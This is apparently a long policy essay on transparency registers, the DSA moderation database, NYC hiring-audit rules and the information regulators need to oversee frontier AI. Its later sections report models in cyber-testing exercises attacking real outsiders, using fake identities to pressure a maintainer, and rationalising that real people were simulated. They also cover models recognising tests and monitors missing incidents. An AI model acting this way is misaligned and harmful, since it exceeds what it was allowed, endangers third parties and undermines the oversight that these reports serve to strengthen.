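There is less evidence about the agencies themselves. Van Vliet examined six organisations and found that publishing an entry involved listing their algorithms, sorting them by risk and collecting the documentation. As one concrete result, the competition regulator updated its internal list. But the interviewee who spoke of a "disciplining effect" was predicting it, by analogy with civil servants who know that the public can watch them, and Nieuwenhuizen calls the effect potential. A better list is useful,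 but to find out whether the algorithms also improved, someone would have to compare them before and after registration.

Interviews like these are a good way to learn why overseers ignore a register, but they can't show how many do, and their findings go out of date quickly. Most of these interviews seem to have taken place by October 2023. In August 2023, the register held about an eighth of the entries it has now.

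User research for the interior ministry, which runs the register, was more favourable. For ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a researcher spoke to 50 people in 43 conversations, eight of which included overseers, and watched them click through the site. Most found it clear, easy to use and reliable. This is consistent with Nieuwenhuizen, because a website can be easy to use and still lack what an inspector needs. The most common complaint was about empty or badly completed fields. Some people doubted that the register was complete because they knew that an agency had carried out a data protection assessment that its entry did not mention.

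Rotterdam's municipal register has a similar problem. *The map is not the territory* (2025), a workshop paper, reports that the city's Court of Auditors found it unclear whom the register was meant to inform. The paper describes the entries as too technical for residents and not technical enough for experts.

At least one watchdog has used the national register. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), a report for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, uses the register and other public documents to examine how the ten largest Dutch municipalities comply with the GDPR when they use algorithms. Even incomplete entries could help, because Bagchi already had a legal question and a list of organisations to ask about.

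An overseer with no specific question to investigate needs some sign of where things are going wrong, and registers rarely provide one. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, said in its *Rapportage AI algoritmerisicos Nederland najaar 2023* (2023) that only a few overseers were receiving reports of incidents involving algorithms. It suggested that organisations might be disclosing too little about their use of algorithms and that there were too few requirements to report incidents.

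### What a statement of reasons contains

The European Union's public database of statements of reasons is a much larger test. It held 2.8 billion records by January 2024, four months after its launch.

Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (*Automated Transparency*, 2024) counted 33 fields in each record, only eight of them always mandatory. The fields cover what the platform did, when it acted, whether software detected the content or made the decision, and whether the content broke the law or the platform's own terms. Platforms give the facts behind the decision in free text. To protect privacy, the record includes neither the post nor a link to it, so nobody can use the record to judge whether the platform was right.

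The free-text explanations rarely help. In 131 million records from ten days in November 2023, Google Shopping used the same standard passage in 99.5% of its submissions. TikTok wrote in 98.5% of its submissions that it had acted on its own initiative. Facebook and Instagram chose between two sentences, one for content that had violated the terms of use and one for accounts that had. AliExpress often gave a specific reason, such as a seller entering the wrong brand name, so detail is possible at this scale. However, most of its explanations were in Chinese.

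*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets out ten questions that a record of a decision should answer, and finds that the database's format covers four in full, two in part and four not at all. For example, a reader can't learn how to challenge the decision or whether the same facts would lead to it again. The user's own notice covers appeals, but the public version has no field for them. In 18 of 25 real records, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. The sample is tiny and the ten questions are Brandes's own, but the result fits what Kaushal and colleagues found in a far larger set.

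The records also can't show how much illegal content platforms remove. Kaushal and colleagues found that platforms cited a breach of their terms in 99.8% of the records and the law in only 0.2%. Some of the content removed for breaching terms may also have been illegal. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest say they file content under their own rules when it breaks both those rules and the law. Of the eight platforms studied in that paper, only Snapchat systematically marked the overlap, and it did so in 28.9% of cases.

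Monitoring illegal content is one of the database's three legal purposes, along with transparency and scrutiny of moderation. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.52 billion records in *Big data, small answers* and concluded that the database falls short of its objectives. They argue that the design of the form and the ways of accessing the data hinder analysis before it begins. Platforms also file records only when they act, so a regulator can't use the database to find out how much illegal content stayed online.

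### Did platforms act differently around an election?

In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) tried to use the database much as a regulator might. The largest platforms had said in their risk assessments that they took special measures for the June 2024 European Parliament elections. The researchers looked for signs of these measures in 1.58 billion records that eight social media platforms filed for March to October.

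The number of actions and the time platforms took to act stayed broadly stable. The researchers compared the eight most prominent spikes in activity with ordinary days, and could link only one to the elections. That spike came on 11 September, when LinkedIn acted against a batch of comments containing election misinformation, about 45 days after users had posted them. The researchers could see this link because LinkedIn had chosen the specific category for harm to civic debate or elections. TikTok suspended a large number of accounts on 10 May, but the reasons it gave were too general to show what the accounts had done.

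The totals may have stayed stable because platforms changed nothing, because they took measures that produce no records, such as setting up a dedicated team, or because they removed more election material without it showing in the data. TikTok filed 646 million records in these eight months, about 2.6 million a day. Removing 5,000 extra election posts every day would have raised its total by only 0.2%, so the change would have been visible only if TikTok had labelled those posts precisely.

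The European Commission opened proceedings against Facebook, Instagram and X over risks to elections and civic debate. Tessa and colleagues expected the platforms' alleged shortcomings to show up in the database, but did not find them there.

Some of the data was also implausible. X reported that people, not software, had made 99% of its decisions, and that they had done so with no delay after the content was published. Yet it mostly moderated synthetic media such as deepfakes, which are hard to detect by hand. On one day, TikTok filed more than 12,000 records with decisions dated before the content was published. These were only about 0.1% of that day's records, but a simple automatic check would have caught them.

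*Trading nuance for scale*, which analysed 439 million records from the database's first four months, is more favourable. It concludes that, despite its shortcomings, the database lets researchers and civil society take part in oversight. They have certainly used it to find problems. Without the database, outsiders could not have noticed that X's account of its moderation was hard to believe.

### Are the categories to blame?

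Platforms must assign each decision to one of 17 categories, three of which are catch-alls. In the election study, platforms used a broad category for content outside the "scope of platform service" in about 41% of recent records on average, almost the same share as when the database opened. The usual explanation is that platforms choose the least informative label.

Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) argue in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the form is partly responsible. Its catch-all category for breaches of a platform's terms lists nudity, age restrictions and prohibited goods as examples, but other categories cover much of the same content. Any breach of a specific rule also breaches the terms, so two categories are often correct, and platforms have no instruction about which to choose. Many rules also don't concern harmful content. For example, no category fits when a marketplace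 suspends a seller for failing an identity check.

This overlap is visible in the published form and is the study's best evidence. The researchers also had a language model match 447 policy documents from 31 services to the categories, and it put 21.4% of its matches in the catch-all. That figure is much weaker evidence, because when one of the researchers checked 75 passages, only about 30% of the model's matches to the specific categories agreed with hers. The paper also describes the 99.8% from the earlier study as the share of records in a catch-all category, but it is the share that cite the platform's terms in any category.

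Platforms all use the same form but still have some choice in how they fill it in. YouTube and Snapchat greatly reduced their use of the broad category within a year, while Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used it more. A better form would probably help, but a regulator would also have to reject vague answers where a precise one was available.

### When two disclosures disagree

Platforms also publish summary reports under the DSA, and since July 2025 they have had to use a common template. Trujillo and colleagues compared the first of these reports with 630 million database records for the same six months. Both columns of the table show actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, so the columns should match.

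| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| Snapchat | 0.7 | 19.8 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 | 30.0 |
| X | None | 20.9 |

Mislabelled records can't explain all of this. Snapchat attributed another 1.76 million database records to notices from people reporting illegal content, but its report lists only 2,961 such actions. Even if all those records belonged in the table, Snapchat's database total would be about 2.4 million, far below 19.8 million. Spam may explain part of the gap. The DSA does not require statements of reasons for removing deceptive bulk advertising, but platforms may still count those removals in their reports.

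A mismatch gives a regulator a precise question to ask but doesn't show which figure is wrong. Independent data can sometimes indicate which one is. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Trujillo and colleagues added 8.5 million businesses and 2 million foreign tourists to the population, and YouTube's figure was still 65% higher. User numbers matter because the DSA's strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU.

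Reports can also arrive too late to be useful. X filed almost nothing for the first eight weeks of the period, and it filed records a median of 31 days after making the decisions. An overseer using the database to follow a fast-moving event such as an election would typically have seen X's decisions about a month late.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires some employers to publish a test result instead of an explanation. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that relies on an automated tool to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.7. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

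In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the disclosures required by New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Employers whose audits turn out badly also have an incentive to decide that the law does not apply to them.

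In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

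Complaints are a poor basis for enforcing this kind of law because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. The results of a review also depend heavily on who examines the material. Two sets of officials reviewed the same companies, and one found a single case while the other found 17.

### Overseers who looked inside

In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms against published requirements for governance, data and models, privacy, security and ethics. It examined the algorithms directly, whereas its later count of AI systems relied on agencies' own lists. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The police, for instance, had not checked a crime-prediction system for bias.

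A register entry could easily have described that system accurately without revealing the missing check. The auditors found it because they had a list of things to look for and the power to demand evidence. But the audit took a specialist team and covered nine algorithms, fewer than 1% of the number now in the Dutch register. An audit office can't examine them all, and a register could help it choose which to examine, provided the riskiest algorithms were in it.

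In its case against X, the Commission used both the company's disclosures and stronger investigative powers. When it opened proceedings in December 2023, it said it had drawn on X's risk assessment, transparency report and answers to a formal request for information. Investigators then analysed internal company documents and interviewed experts. Two years later, the Commission fined X €120 million for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate advertisement archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data.

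The required reports helped start the investigation, and the documents X had to hand over helped finish it. The case is weaker evidence about algorithms, because none of the three violations concerned how X's software ranks or removes posts. Outsiders could also see much of the problem themselves, since anyone could buy a badge or search the archive.

### Should a regulator ask for an explanation or a test?

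The economists Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess analysed this choice in *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021). In their model, a lender chooses a scoring algorithm that may be too complex for the regulator to understand in full. Both want accurate predictions, but their interests differ on some point, such as how many creditworthy people from one group the lender may refuse. The regulator has three main options:

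1. It can allow only algorithms simple enough for it to understand completely.
2. It can allow complex algorithms and require a simplified explanation of how they behave overall.
3. It can allow complex algorithms and require a targeted test of the point in dispute, such as the gap in refusals between groups.

Blattner and colleagues show that banning complex algorithms is wasteful if the two sides' interests differ only moderately and the best algorithm is sufficiently complex. An overall explanation is generally a poor substitute for a ban, because an algorithm can deduct points from a small group with little effect on the average, and a short summary may leave those deductions out. A targeted test would look for them.

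An invented example shows why it matters how much a lender's interests differ from the regulator's. Suppose that requiring a simple algorithm causes 40 extra mistakes per 1,000 applicants. A complex algorithm avoids these, but the lender adjusts it to suit itself, which does as much harm as 100 mistakes. An overall explanation would let the regulator prevent a quarter of that harm, and a targeted test would let it prevent four-fifths. The last column repeats the calculation for a lender whose interests differ much more.

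| What the regulator requires | Harm remaining, moderate conflict | Harm remaining, severe conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 300 |
| A simple algorithm | 40 | 40 |
| An overall explanation | 75 | 225 |
| A targeted test | 20 | 60 |

The targeted test is best for the first lender and the simple algorithm for the second. With these numbers, the simple algorithm is better when the lender's adjustments would do more harm than 200 mistakes. When Blattner and colleagues applied their model to American consumer credit data, complex algorithms with targeted tests did better than simple, transparent ones for both the lender and the regulator.

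The result depends on the regulator knowing which harm to test for, receiving an accurate test result for the algorithm actually in use, and being able to reject an algorithm that fails. The lender knows what the test measures, so it can still pursue its own interests in ways the test does not cover. New York's bias audit is a targeted test, but the city did not know which employers had to take it and could not fail them for a low ratio.

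The model also concerns only what a regulator should ask for, not the reasons that a refused applicant needs.

### What made disclosures usable

The overseers who got furthest knew what they were looking for. The Dutch auditors had requirements to check against, whereas users of the Dutch register could not say what its entries were supposed to prove. In the European database, one precise label on LinkedIn's records was more useful for the election question than hundreds of millions of vague ones. Tessa and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators choose a few important fields and require platforms to complete them consistently, particularly for risks such as election interference.

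Overseers also need something to compare a disclosure with. A second report or a population count can expose an impossible figure, but finding the correct figure usually requires access to internal data. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking database records against both the platforms' reports and their internal data. China's internet regulator has test accounts for new chatbots, which give it another kind of check.

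The election study lists the skills a regulator would need to use the database well: large-scale data analysis, legal knowledge of the DSA, and expertise in elections and disinformation. Few national authorities are likely to have all three, and the New York department struggled with a much easier task.

Dutch overseers already have broad powers to investigate government algorithms, so a register doesn't need to give them every detail. *The map is not the territory* suggests using a register to direct people to fuller information elsewhere in the organisation. On that view, an entry should list which assessments exist and who holds them, so that an overseer with a reason to look could demand the documents.

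## What would overseers of more capable AI systems need to know?

A parking-fine algorithm does one job, so an inspector can work out most of what could go wrong from an honest account of its purpose, data and rules. The same kind of account for a frontier model, even if accurate, would not help her tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. The developer would list the purpose as carrying out whatever tasks users describe, the inputs as text, images and files, and the main factors as billions of numbers set by training, which nobody can read as rules.

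Such a form would miss a large difference between two models from the same company. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave eight recent models 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each several times (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected with the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, although the two models have the same purpose, inputs and main factors.

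A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, so its developer can't assess them one by one. The developer also doesn't program the model's abilities individually, but trains it on a large amount of material and then tests it to find out what it can do. The model may also work as an agent, pursuing a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, and the steps may cause harm together even if each one looks ordinary. The developer's own staff may use the model before release, when a public register would have no entry for it.

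### What to ask for, and why

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers report to governments, to each other and to independent experts, and they chose what to include based on what would help those recipients decide what to do. McKernon and colleagues argued in *AI Model Registries* (2024) for a government register of frontier models, like those that exist for other products with large economic effects or risks. A government could use it to track what the leading models can do and to write rules for models with particular capabilities. The register would establish which models exist and who is responsible for them. The table lists what else an overseer would need, whether the register contains that information or only records where to find it.

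| What the overseer needs to know | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities, and how hard testers tried to bring them out | Whether the developer may release the model, and to whom |
| Behaviour in tests and in real use | How much the model may do without a person checking |
| Safeguards, and evidence that they work | Whether to require stronger ones |
| Use inside the company | Whether oversight has to start before release |
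| Incidents and near misses | Whether to investigate, warn others or suspend a use |
| Changes since the last report | Whether earlier test results still apply |
| Who can stop the system, and how fast | Whether anyone could contain a failure |

The rows on abilities, safeguards and incidents follow Kolt and colleagues closely. Most of the case for the others comes from later events.

Overseers need to know how much effort went into a test, because a model that fails at a task in a half-hearted test may succeed in a serious one. In an appendix on biological risks, Kolt and colleagues suggest reporting the size and skills of the testing team, along with any extra training or tools it gave the model. AISI's exercises show how results can mislead without such details. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. But in 153 of its 200 runs,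 Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could process before the exercise was over, and Järviniemi and colleagues think that longer tests might have produced a higher rate. The models also differed in why they held back. GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning mainly cited harm or the limits of the task, while Opus 4.8's mainly cited practical obstacles. A model's stated reasons are never certain to be accurate, but if these are, Opus 4.8 would be the more dangerous of the two wherever an attack was easier.

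A bare list of safeguards can mislead in a similar way. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises that a contractor had mistakenly connected to the internet. The company tested its own defences by replaying the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and the filters in its coding product would have blocked two. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the most serious incident, because the model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated that as true. An overseer who knew only the names of these safeguards would have had no reason to prefer one to another.

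Developers can also measure how well safeguards hold up against people trying to get around them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set out to build an automated search for ways around its filters on chemical and biological weapons. The search had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's reward scheme for outside hackers. Anthropic declared the goal met in October 2026. It ran both sides of the comparison, so a regulator would want to see the underlying results.

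Internal use deserves its own row because some problems appear only there. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before giving its staff wider use of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, as an agent. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use by staff. One day was too short to test long-running tasks across a network. Some laboratory tests now imitate internal use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and confirmed no case of it. This is reassuring about those models in those tasks, but problems could still appear later in use, as they did with Mythos Preview.

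Even a small correction can change how much an overseer should rely on a report. Anthropic (2026) published a risk report on Mythos Preview in April and amended it within days. According to its changelog, one amendment clarified that the company had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. A regulator who relied on the first version might have thought the monitoring was better tested than it was, but the changelog would let her find the correction quickly.

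### A test that got out of hand

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to find out the most that a capable attacker could get out of the models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. A human reviewer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

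What facts would have helped, and when?

Before the test, AISI had to decide whether to connect the models to the internet. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's system card (its published report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards) would not have prompted AISI to reconsider, because in it Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. On the narrow question of attacking outsiders, AISI measured rates of 60% for Mythos 5 and 8% for Opus 4.8 in later exercises, although the shortened runs of Opus 4.8 exaggerate the gap.

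AISI would have found it more useful to know that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the public library that supplies most software written in Python, during one of the exercises Anthropic regularly runs before a release. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. This was the most serious of Anthropic's own four incidents, but Anthropic disclosed it only on 30 July, two days after AISI had shut down its own test. If Anthropic had spotted the attack when it happened and told its testing partners, AISI would have had a strong reason to keep Mythos 5 off the internet.

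AISI also needed to know whether the exercise was solvable. In some runs, faulty instructions put the intended route off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with those instructions. Faulty instructions can't fully explain the attacks on outsiders, because the model also made them in runs where it had everything it needed.

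While the test was running, AISI needed to know what the agents were doing on the internet. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, but AISI had no monitoring designed to follow an exercise live. Its security staff noticed on the morning of the 28th, when a general alarm flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The staff could stop the system quickly, but for up to three days they did not know that they should. XenoSpectrum reports that the worst run ended only when the model used up its allowance of text.

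Stopping a run also didn't undo everything the agent had done. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, along with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Overseers should ask who will find and remove what a system has left elsewhere, as well as who can switch it off.

In the following days, the people affected needed a warning, and other testers needed to know that their own set-ups might be unsafe. AISI informed GitHub, which hosted the project, contacted others affected, and published its account on 4 August. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that AISI scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour. A reporting system limited to actual harm would have collected none of this. Kolt and colleagues had criticised existing incident databases for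 this limitation. AISI wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

Working out why the model did it took until October. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. If it had made an honest mistake, clearer instructions might prevent a repetition. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by restarting the model from just before it submitted the code. To the summary of earlier work it was relying on, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise, then let it continue with simulated tools. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

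Yet when the researchers asked the model directly, with most of the edits in place, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often worthless. For example, it pointed out that the project contained a configuration file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have one too. The bad arguments all favoured carrying on. The researchers take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", though they have only what the model said and did to support that. The practical lesson for an overseer is that a written warning clearly did not protect outsiders reliably.

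Anthropic had similarly changed its mind. In July it described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have relied solely on the model's stated beliefs. It also disclosed the fourth incident, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 records had missed. Staff discovered the gap while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They then searched some 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

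Kolt and colleagues left open whether reports should be due on a schedule or after a triggering event. These cases suggest at least two deadlines for an incident. An overseer needs the basic facts within days (what happened, to whom, in how many runs, and whether it has stopped), but the explanation should be due later, because one written that quickly is likely to be wrong. The report should also include how many records the company searched and how, because the number of incidents it finds depends on the search.

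### When a model recognises the test

Newer Anthropic models did far better in AISI's exercises. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs, and Opus 5.5 never did. Anthropic thinks improved training may be part of the reason. Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out that the newer models also did better because they more often recognised that AISI was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, much less often than the newer models did.

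This could make test scores misleading. Suppose two models would each do something harmful in 30% of real tasks of a certain kind, but never when they detect that they are being tested. If the first detects 10% of tests and the second detects 90%, the first will do something harmful in 27% of test runs and the second in 3%. The second would look nine times safer to a regulator, although both are equally dangerous in real use.

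A perfect score is also weaker evidence when the model recognises exercises as tests. AISI ran Opus 5.5 through 300 exercises, and the model never attempted a delivery. If it had treated all 300 as real, this would be good evidence that the true rate of attempts in such tasks is below 1%, since at a 1% rate the chance of seeing no attempts is only about 5% (0.99 to the power of 300). But if it had recognised 270 of them as tests, only the other 30 would count, and no attempts in 30 exercises is compatible with a rate of up to about 10%.

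Researchers can sometimes measure directly how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by a Google DeepMind team, discusses an Anthropic experiment on an older model, Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%, but it rose to about 8% when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test. The suppression may also have disturbed the model in other ways, so the true rate is not necessarily 8%, but 0% was evidently too low.

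A related problem biases scores in the opposite direction. A model that treats its surroundings as fake may behave worse than it would in a real setting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning included a correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. The 32% may therefore overstate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously in such cases. Mythos 5 made the same claim about real people, and OpenAI has found models stating that they are in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. If a company handles a million such tasks, that rate means a model wrongly describes real work as a simulation in 7,600 of them.

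An overseer who receives a model's test score should also be told how often the model suspected that its conduct was being tested and how often it thought its surroundings were fake. Both rates are minimum estimates, since a model may notice a test without writing that down. Records of real use provide a partial check, because nobody has to make the situation convincing. However, they accumulate slowly and come too late to inform the decision to release the model.

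### What each kind of access can establish

Most of these findings depended on access that an ordinary customer doesn't have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers information such as training methods, data and the company's own test results. The table adds a fourth kind, which AISI had.

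| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of the public version | That a behaviour occurs, and how often in the cases tried | What the model could do without its filters |
| The same with filters off, plus the full written reasoning | Abilities closer to the maximum, and the reasons the model gives | Whether those reasons are the real ones |
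| Internal workings | Whether further training or stronger attacks bring out hidden abilities, and whether internal activity fits the stated reasons | How the behaviour arose |
| Training records, internal tests and staff | Possible causes, and facts that the company left out | Behaviour that nobody has looked for |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Such access yields concrete evidence about the actual system, works for every type of model, and lets evaluators easily repeat their questions. Casper and colleagues object to audits that stop at black-box access, which is compatible with treating it as a minimum. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because a finding of no dangerous abilities is much weaker evidence from someone who spent a week with the public chatbot than from someone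 who could retrain the model.

The investigations of Mythos 5 ran into the limits in the table. AISI's researchers showed that adding facts to the summary did not change the model's behaviour. They suspected that training had favoured reasoning that lets a task go ahead, but they could not check because they had no information about the training. Anthropic had that information and found no single root cause for the similar reasoning in its own incident, though it found that more training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced such reasoning. METR's agreement with Anthropic goes further than AISI's access in one respect, by letting METR interview employees, who may share confidential information.

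Access to the model can also reveal inconsistencies that a questionnaire would miss. In Anthropic's investigation, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it no outside observer would see its answers. An overseer who only asked the model what it had been doing would have received the less candid answers.

### How far anyone can see inside

If a model's written reasoning can mislead, the obvious alternative is to examine its computation directly, which researchers call interpretability. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and work out how these produce behaviour. A complete account has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team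 made a similar change a year earlier.

More limited tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text are progressing, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them. Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Anthropic's analysis of the Mythos 5 incident fits that assessment, since the internal evidence only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

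Overseers increasingly need such tools because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Overseers who depend on reading what models write will probably learn less from it with each generation.

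For now, a developer could not comply with a law that required a full explanation of why a frontier model acted as it did. A regulator could instead ask how well a monitor performs on known cases. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless ones. Among a million runs, 10 of them harmful, it would catch 9 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Whether the monitor is useful depends on whether the company has staff to review those alarms, which a regulator could not learn from a general description of the monitor.

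### Secrecy, security and cost

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that developers have reasons to resist reporting. Reports could give trade secrets to competitors, damage a company's reputation or supply evidence for lawsuits. A duty to disclose test results might also lead some companies to test less. The proposed remedies include sending commercial details only to governments, removing company names from what competitors see, and protecting companies from liability for what they report. Liability protection should ensure that a company is no worse off for reporting an incident than for hiding it, while people harmed in the incident keep their legal claims.

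The strongest argument for secrecy is that disclosure can itself create safety risks. A precise account of how a model got into a system is useful to the next attacker, and each additional office that holds a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, gives thieves another place to steal them. AISI and Anthropic found a workable compromise for the July records, in which a few researchers at each organisation saw the full versions and a larger group saw copies without the sensitive details. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let auditors examine a model closely without exposing it. An overseer who only needs to decide whether to suspend a product can usually do so without the details that would help an attacker.

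Testing has risks of its own. The July attacks started from computers at AISI, a government institute whose staff had switched off the filters that might have prevented them. AISI has since tightened internet access and is introducing live monitoring. A rule that gave dozens of authorities the same access would make such accidents more likely unless all of them had comparable security. Kolt and colleagues therefore expect recipients of the information to be able to protect it, understand it, act on it and stay independent of the companies. They suggest that specialised agencies might receive the reports on their own subjects, so that an authority on biological risks would not have to assess computer attacks.

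Some items cost less to provide than others. Anthropic's search of 481 million records was a large undertaking even though software read them, and METR's review was to take at least eight weeks. A smaller developer might struggle with either. But it costs little to record which models exist, who can shut them down, what has changed since the last report and whether anything has gone wrong. Regulators could require those facts for every frontier model and keep deep audits for models whose tests reveal dangerous abilities. This works only if developers run the first tests honestly and make them hard enough, since a developer that barely tries to find a dangerous ability would also escape the audit that might have found it.

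## How do existing filings compare with what those overseers need?

An overseer who gathered every filing described so far would still know little about a frontier model. The table compares those filings, and the newer laws for frontier developers, with the list of needs above. Each cell shows what a scheme requires organisations to disclose about the systems it covers, whether or not they comply. "Partly" means the scheme covers only some of the item. The word in brackets is the audience.

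| What the overseer needs | Dutch and UK registers | China's algorithm filing | China's large-model filing | DSA database | US state laws | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models exist, and who is responsible | Partly (public) | Public | Public | Absent | Partly (public) | Public |
| Dangerous abilities, and testers' effort | Absent | Absent | Partly (regulator) | Absent | Partly (public) | Regulator only |
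| Behaviour in tests and real use | Partly (public) | Partly (regulator) | Partly (regulator) | Partly (public) | Partly (public) | Partly (regulator) |
| Safeguards, and evidence that they work | Partly (public) | Partly (regulator) | Partly (regulator) | Absent | Partly (public) | Regulator only |
| Use inside the company | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly (regulator) | Partly (regulator) |
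| Incidents and near misses | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly (regulator) | Partly (regulator) |
| Changes since the last report | Partly (public) | Partly (regulator) | Partly (regulator) | Absent | Partly (public) | Regulator only |
| Who can stop the system, and how fast | Partly (public) | Partly (regulator) | Partly (regulator) | Absent | Absent | Partly (regulator) |

Fifteen of the 32 cells for the four older schemes are "absent", and eight of those are in the rows on internal use and incidents. These gaps reflect the schemes' purposes. Dutch and British officials describe tools their governments use, Chinese companies file services open to the public, and platforms record what they did to posts. None of these schemes covers a model that a company uses only for its own research.

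China's ordinary algorithm filing requires companies to report changes promptly. But if a developer retrained a model to behave quite differently, the short description on file might still fit.

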